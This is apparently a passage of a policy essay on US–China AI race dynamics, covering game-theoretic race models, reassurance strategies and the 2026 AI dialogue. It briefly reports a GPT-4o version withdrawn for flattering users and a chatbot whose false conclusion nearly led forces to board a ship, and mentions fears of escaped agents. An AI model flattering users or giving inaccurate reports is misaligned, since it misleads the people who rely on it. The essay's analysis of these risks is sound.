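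*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which rivals are not always safer when each knows how far the other has got.

Teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

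With two teams, their equilibrium choices depend on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose safety of µ/2e.
- If each knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses its lead divided by e.

No team goes above 1, which is complete safety. Putting numbers into the paper's formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

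| | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Learning each other's capabilities raises the risk of disaster if the teams are close, but lowers it if one is far ahead. Suppose, in the first row, that one team has a capability of 1.2 and the other 1.0. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses safety of 0.6 and the risk is 40%. If they learn that they are only 0.2 apart, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the risk doubles to 80%. But if they learn that the second team's capability is only 0.1, the leader chooses complete safety and the risk falls to zero.

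Complete ignorance is safest because a team that cannot tell where it stands has little reason to gamble. But it isn't a realistic policy because developers now test their own models constantly, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Openness is worse in the first row and better in the second, where the teams are less hostile and capability varies less.

### What luck changes

The higher score always wins in that model, although real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it for a race between two states. They keep the choice between safety and speed but make the chance of winning depend on how decisive a lead is:

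P(state 1 wins) = exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

Here k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m is decisiveness, meaning how strongly a lead in k affects the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 in k gives a state a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 88% if m is 20. A state therefore gains more from cutting corners on safety as m rises.

In the plotted case, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the race is safer with both states' capabilities public if m is below 6, and safer with each state knowing only its own if m is above 6. When small leads matter little, a leader with a close rival soon stops thinking a gamble is worthwhile.

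Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with Cold War races. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and American officials who believed they were behind rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented much of that build-up. But accurate information can also speed up a race. When the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed a close competitor, the United States hurried to launch its own satellite. These examples make the mechanism plausible but do not test it. The missile race also began with a Soviet bluff, so it is better evidence about false information than about secrecy.

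Exchanging test scores is safest for a government early on, when nobody can be sure that a small lead will last, and most dangerous when two countries are close and think the race is nearly over. Nobody can measure m directly, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will probably believe it is high when they expect rapid progress, as automated AI research encourages them to do.

This does not mean governments should keep their scores secret. Neither model includes a preventive attack, which a sudden revelation could provoke. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. And in both models, each side can cut its safety after learning the other's strength. If auditors could hold both sides to a safety level of at least 0.8, the risk of disaster in the basic versions would be at most 20%, however close the race. Rivals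 should therefore try to agree on minimum safety rules before they exchange detailed scores, or at least at the same time.

### Kreps and Brundage on speed

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether faster development would make the world safer. Kreps blames uncertainty about rivals for most of the danger. She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, and fears that slow, fragmented development would produce secret systems during that time that fail unpredictably. She thinks faster development that others could observe would shorten the period of uncertainty.

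She also expects AGI to help in a crisis. It could predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and if both governments used similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other. She accepts that such systems could make errors that compound from one decision to the next.

Brundage thinks speed is the problem. He notes that developers' own documents describe outside tests lasting from days to weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Better procedures explain some of the change, but he argues that they can't explain all of it, because fewer faults would then reach the public. OpenAI, for example, still had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. He adds that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each let the company relax its safeguards if competitors relax theirs.

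Brundage and Kreps also disagree about timing. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the uncertain period that Kreps wants to shorten will be brief anyway, and going faster would cut little from it while leaving less time for testing.

Brundage has the better evidence on this point. OpenAI's repairs took weeks in August and September, and a faster schedule would have left less time for them. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model also raises a problem for Kreps, because public information may do the most harm in a race that is both fast and open. But she is right that secrecy can waste the benefits of going slowly, as the third reading of OpenAI's pauses shows. A slower pace would reassure a rival more if the developer published the measurements Kreps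 wants, such as test results and the scale of its training.

### Whether an American lead protects anyone else

Bessent's claim that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models suggests a different way to resolve the conflict between reassurances. He made it in a CNBC interview, where he also said competition would not affect the understanding with China on keeping humans involved in military decisions, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

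The race model partly supports his view. When both capabilities are public, a leader whose advantage is at least as large as the enmity between the teams chooses complete safety. In the first row of the table, this happens in one race out of four. A comfortable lead can therefore allow a developer to be cautious, and if Americans had such a lead, they might reasonably be less afraid of both Chinese cyberattacks and their own developers' haste.

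China's fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage grows with that rival's lead. The model also leaves out much of what a worried rival could do, such as stealing or sabotaging the leader's work, and it assumes that a leader with time to be careful will use it that way. A real leader might use the time to extend its advantage.

Washington could make its claim more believable by committing part of the lead to testing. Suppose American developers were four months ahead and the government required a month of outside tests before a company used a new frontier model, even internally. If an evaluator acceptable to Beijing could confirm that the model was used only for those tests during that month, Chinese officials would have evidence of both care and restraint. The United States would give up some of the speed that makes its lead frightening while still staying ahead.

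## Putting the steps in order and judging whether they worked

Two states that distrust each other have to settle who moves first and how far to go. A government that held back its developers' best models for a month of outside tests, for example, would give something up before it knew whether its rival would respond. Both states also need some way to tell afterward whether the step worked.

### Osgood's small steps

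The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One state announces a modest concession, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise in return, and invites its rival to do something similar. If the rival does, the next concession is bigger. If the rival takes advantage, the state retaliates in proportion and later tries another small step. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* explains that Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough to leave American security intact.

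President Kennedy knew the book, according to the Belfer Center. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The hotline agreement followed within days, and in August a treaty banned all tests except those underground. The sequence fits Osgood's method, but the governments had been negotiating over tests for years and the Cuban crisis had frightened both, so GRIT alone does not explain the agreements.

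A small step is weaker evidence than a large one. In the earlier example, the foreign audit lowered the rival's estimate of a race from 50% to 25%, because only 30% of racing states would accept it. If 70% of racing states and 90% of restrained states would take a smaller step, such as reporting an old incident, that step would lower the estimate from 50% to only about 44%. Five such steps would lower it to 22% if each counted as separate evidence, but a racing state that has taken the first can easily take four more of the same size. If every state that took the first step also took the rest, the estimate would stay at 44%. The steps have to become more demanding, so that a racing state eventually refuses one.

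Starting with a small concession limits the sender's losses, because the sender can stop as soon as the rival cheats. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival will exploit a concession, and that the sender would then lose 20 units from a large concession or 2 from a small one. The expected loss from going first is 10 units with the large concession and 1 with the small one.

AI causes two problems for this method. Five steps at three-month intervals take 15 months, and a leading state whose research had doubled in pace would extend its lead by 15 months in that time. Reversible steps also reveal little about how the sender will behave once it is much stronger, since it could reverse them then.

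### Gorbachev's large step

On 7 December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years. He also promised to withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and he made none of this conditional on a Western concession. The offer was well suited to calming fears of a surprise attack on Western Europe, because such an attack would have needed those tanks and NATO could observe their withdrawal.

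Western governments were slow to change their assessments. CIA estimates from before and after the speech show how much it surprised American officials, according to the National Security Archive. George H. W. Bush, then president-elect, said he would need a little time to review the issues. After he took office, some of his officials doubted Gorbachev's sincerity and suspected him of trying to separate the United States from allies such as West Germany, according to the Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*. They also had reason for caution because Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still exceed NATO's after the cuts.

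By April 1990, 16 months after the speech, American intelligence had changed its view of Soviet strength. An assessment that month found that the unilateral cuts had fundamentally degraded the Soviet military, though some fears remained, according to a summary by the Center for History and New Media. But communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe since the speech, so it is impossible to say how much the cuts alone would have achieved.

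The National Security Archive says Bush's delay lost at least a year of possible arms reductions. That may be right, but a new administration had good reason to check that the troops were leaving before it relied on the promise. Some allies hesitated for a less respectable reason. The National Security Archive (2018) reports that senior Italian officials complained to the American envoy Paul Nitze that a public that felt less threatened would be less willing to pay for defence. A state can therefore reassure a rival's citizens and still meet resistance from the ministries whose budgets depend on the threat.

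It would be hard to make an equally convincing gesture with AI. A government could order a tenth of its training chips switched off, but it could switch them on again in a day, whereas an army needs far longer to rebuild a disbanded tank division. To be as convincing, a gesture with AI would have to be slow to undo. The government could, for instance, move the chips to a third country under joint guard.

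### A possible order for AI

Two governments could begin with steps that help both of them even if one is hostile, and leave those that a hostile rival could exploit until later:

1. Each sends the other a notice about an old AI incident and records how long the reply takes.
2. Both adopt the same minimum rules for containing dangerous tests and exchange records of their shutdown drills.
3. They exchange figures for the total computing used in AI research and the test scores of their best internal models.
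4. Evaluators whom both sides accept check those figures, and each government promises not to alter or disable the other's AI systems.
5. Each gives up something it could not quickly recover, such as chips placed under joint guard or a first delivery of promised benefits.

The safety rules come before the scores because rivals may cut corners when they learn how close they are. A racing state could take the first two steps without giving up much, so taking them mainly shows competence. It would probably start making excuses at the third. If automated research is already speeding up, the governments may not have time to take the steps in this order and should agree on the second and third together.

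Some American analysts would stop at the early steps. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and would exclude export controls and access to American models from the talks. Such talks are easier to start and harder to derail, but they leave out most of what a government that feared a race would need to hear.

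### How to tell whether a step worked

A government can judge its reassurance only by what the rival does afterwards, and the signs differ between the three fears.

| Fear | Signs that the rival is reassured | Signs of false success |
|---|---|---|
| Race to decisive advantage | Its intelligence estimates describe the sender as less hostile; it winds down an emergency AI programme; it stops preparing sabotage; it makes a costly concession of its own | Its leaders are friendly while its budgets and export rules stay the same; it is calm only because it thinks it is ahead |
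| Accident | It uses the incident channel to report its own failures; when it receives a warning, it checks its logs before it raises an alert | The channel is silent although incidents continue; the two sides exchange only trivial notices |
| Loss of control | It runs shutdown drills and shares the results; it plans for joint containment of an escaped agent | Both leaders endorse human control, but nobody defines it or practises it |

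The most direct sign that a measure has reassured a rival is a change in the rival's intelligence estimates, but these are usually secret. Published threat assessments and leaks give some idea of them, and budgets may give more. Each sign can also have a cause other than reassurance. A rival may close an emergency programme because it has run out of money, and a defender that finds less sabotage software in its data centres may be facing saboteurs who hide it better. The sender should therefore write down in advance which changes it expects and by what date, so that it cannot later pick whichever sign looks encouraging.

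The incident channel is easier to measure. For each incident, a government can record whether the sender gave warning before the victim noticed, how many days the warning took, and whether the victim's logs matched the warning. For the Medicare breach, OpenAI would pass on the first measure but fail on the second, because its warning took 83 days.

A state may seem reassured when it is calm only because it feels ahead. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve AI talks with China. If so, one very strong Chinese model could make Washington afraid again, even if Beijing's intentions had not changed.

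### The American–Chinese record from Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments acknowledged this publicly. The understanding did not define human control or provide a way to check it. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* notes that little further cooperation on AI followed. The two countries had held an official AI dialogue in Geneva that May. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that they then went more than two years without another. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Geneva meeting stalled, and they want future delegations to pair senior officials with real technical experts.

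Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not formally announced it by then, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

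He Lifeng and Bessent led the first round in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, which is too general to show what they achieved. Both governments included the dialogue and the incident channel in their published texts from the Washington summit a few days later. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs but quotes analysts who valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that it wanted to continue the talks but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

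The two sides' accounts differ most over Shenzhen. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes the Treasury Secretary as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Only the second phrase is limited to important decisions. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". The Chinese account in Global Times (2026) includes Xi's call for human control of AI but no agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

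The definition matters because armed forces are expanding their use of AI. In September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends, so that the human's only role would be to approve it.

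Something similar may already have happened. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, relays a CNN report about American special forces in spring 2026. An intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot, which wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and a boarding team had assembled before a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the case, so the account remains uncertain. If it is accurate, people made every decision, and the chatbot's error still nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, would not have prevented that.

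The table below scores measures from 0 to 4. A measure scores 0 if it does not address the fear, 1 if only one government has described an agreement, 2 if both have acknowledged it, 3 if the rival can check that it is working, and 4 if the rival has changed its conduct as a result. The scores are judgements based on the public record.

| Measure | Race | Accident | Loss of control | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
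| Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | 0 | 2 | 2 | It rules out a launch decided by a machine, in words that neither side can verify, and covers no other weapon |
| Agreement to hold AI talks (May 2026) | 0 | 0 | 0 | It was only a promise to talk, which both sides kept in September |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | 0 | 2 | 2 | The agreed subject is risks and benefits, and Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods, but no published result shows either side's competence |
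| Incident channel (September 2026) | 0 | 2 | 2 | It could carry a warning, but neither government has publicly shown that it works |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Only the American side has described it, without a text or a definition |

Every measure scores 0 on the race. Even the strictest rule on human involvement would let a state dominate its rivals, as long as a person approved each step.

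The two countries' navies have something closer to a 3. According to a Chinese navy statement carried by Elbalad News, they met in Shanghai the same week as the summit, reviewed how each side had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air over the past year, and agreed on an agenda for 2027. The AI dialogue could copy this yearly review, which gives each side a regular occasion to complain about specific breaches. It does not guarantee good conduct, since dangerous encounters have happened despite the rules.

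### What has happened since 20 November

Relations have worsened since Bessent described the understanding on 20 November. Beijing repeated its objections to American chip controls on 23 November. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200, the best AI chip China could buy under licence, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. The Trump administration announced plans for 20% tariffs on Chinese goods, a level consistent with an earlier agreement with Beijing, and warned that it could double them if trade talks collapsed.

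On 30 November China placed export controls on certain advanced robots. Hours later, three American departments and agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports both moves and the Chinese Commerce Ministry's reply of 1 December, which accused Washington of restricting chips and rented computing power to suppress China's AI development.

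That accusation offers some evidence about whether the year's meetings eased the fear of a race. After three summits, a Chinese ministry still publicly describes American policy as an attempt to hold China back. Trump said on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins". These are only public statements, but both suggest that the fear persists, as do the chip rules and tariffs.

Xi and Trump made many friendly gestures in Shenzhen. Xi met Trump at the airport, returning the welcome he had received in September. He had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also quotes Trump telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Even if both men meant it, the assurance would end when either left office.

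Chinese observers disagree about what American conduct shows. In July a commentator quoted by Asia Times called Trump's interest in AI talks a tactic for the midterm elections and predicted that containment would become more obvious after the vote. The November chip rule came within two weeks of the vote. But Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Trump's words in Shenzhen showed the election had not changed his basic approach. The chip rule is stronger evidence than Trump's words, though the Nvidia scandal could also explain its timing.

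The AI talks have survived some friction. Huxiu's commentator notes that on 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers, and that China attended the September round anyway. American negotiators had also kept chip controls off the agenda. But the talks are part of the two countries' trade consultations, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the consultations collapse over tariffs, the AI talks could end too.

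UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Trump and Xi are expected to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and China's ambassador in Seoul called Xi's attendance highly likely, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy warns US-Korea alliance shouldn't become 'tool' against China* (2026). Either meeting would count as progress if it produced a definition of an incident, a named office at each end of the channel and a test message that got an answer, but another statement in favour of human control would not change any score in the table.

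### The fears that no measure yet addresses

The two governments have announced nothing that would show either one how much computing the other uses for AI research, how good its best internal models are, or whether automated research is speeding up. Neither has promised not to interfere with the other's AI systems. The agreements give neither side a way to see how the other's companies contain or stop a model, although most accidents would start at those companies.

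The institutions that could supply this evidence are weak in both China and the United States. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing has many agencies with an interest in AI but none clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of frontier models. It describes the new American evaluation process as voluntary, contested and incomplete. It predicts that the talks will take at least one to two years and produce a set of flexible arrangements rather than a single arms control treaty.
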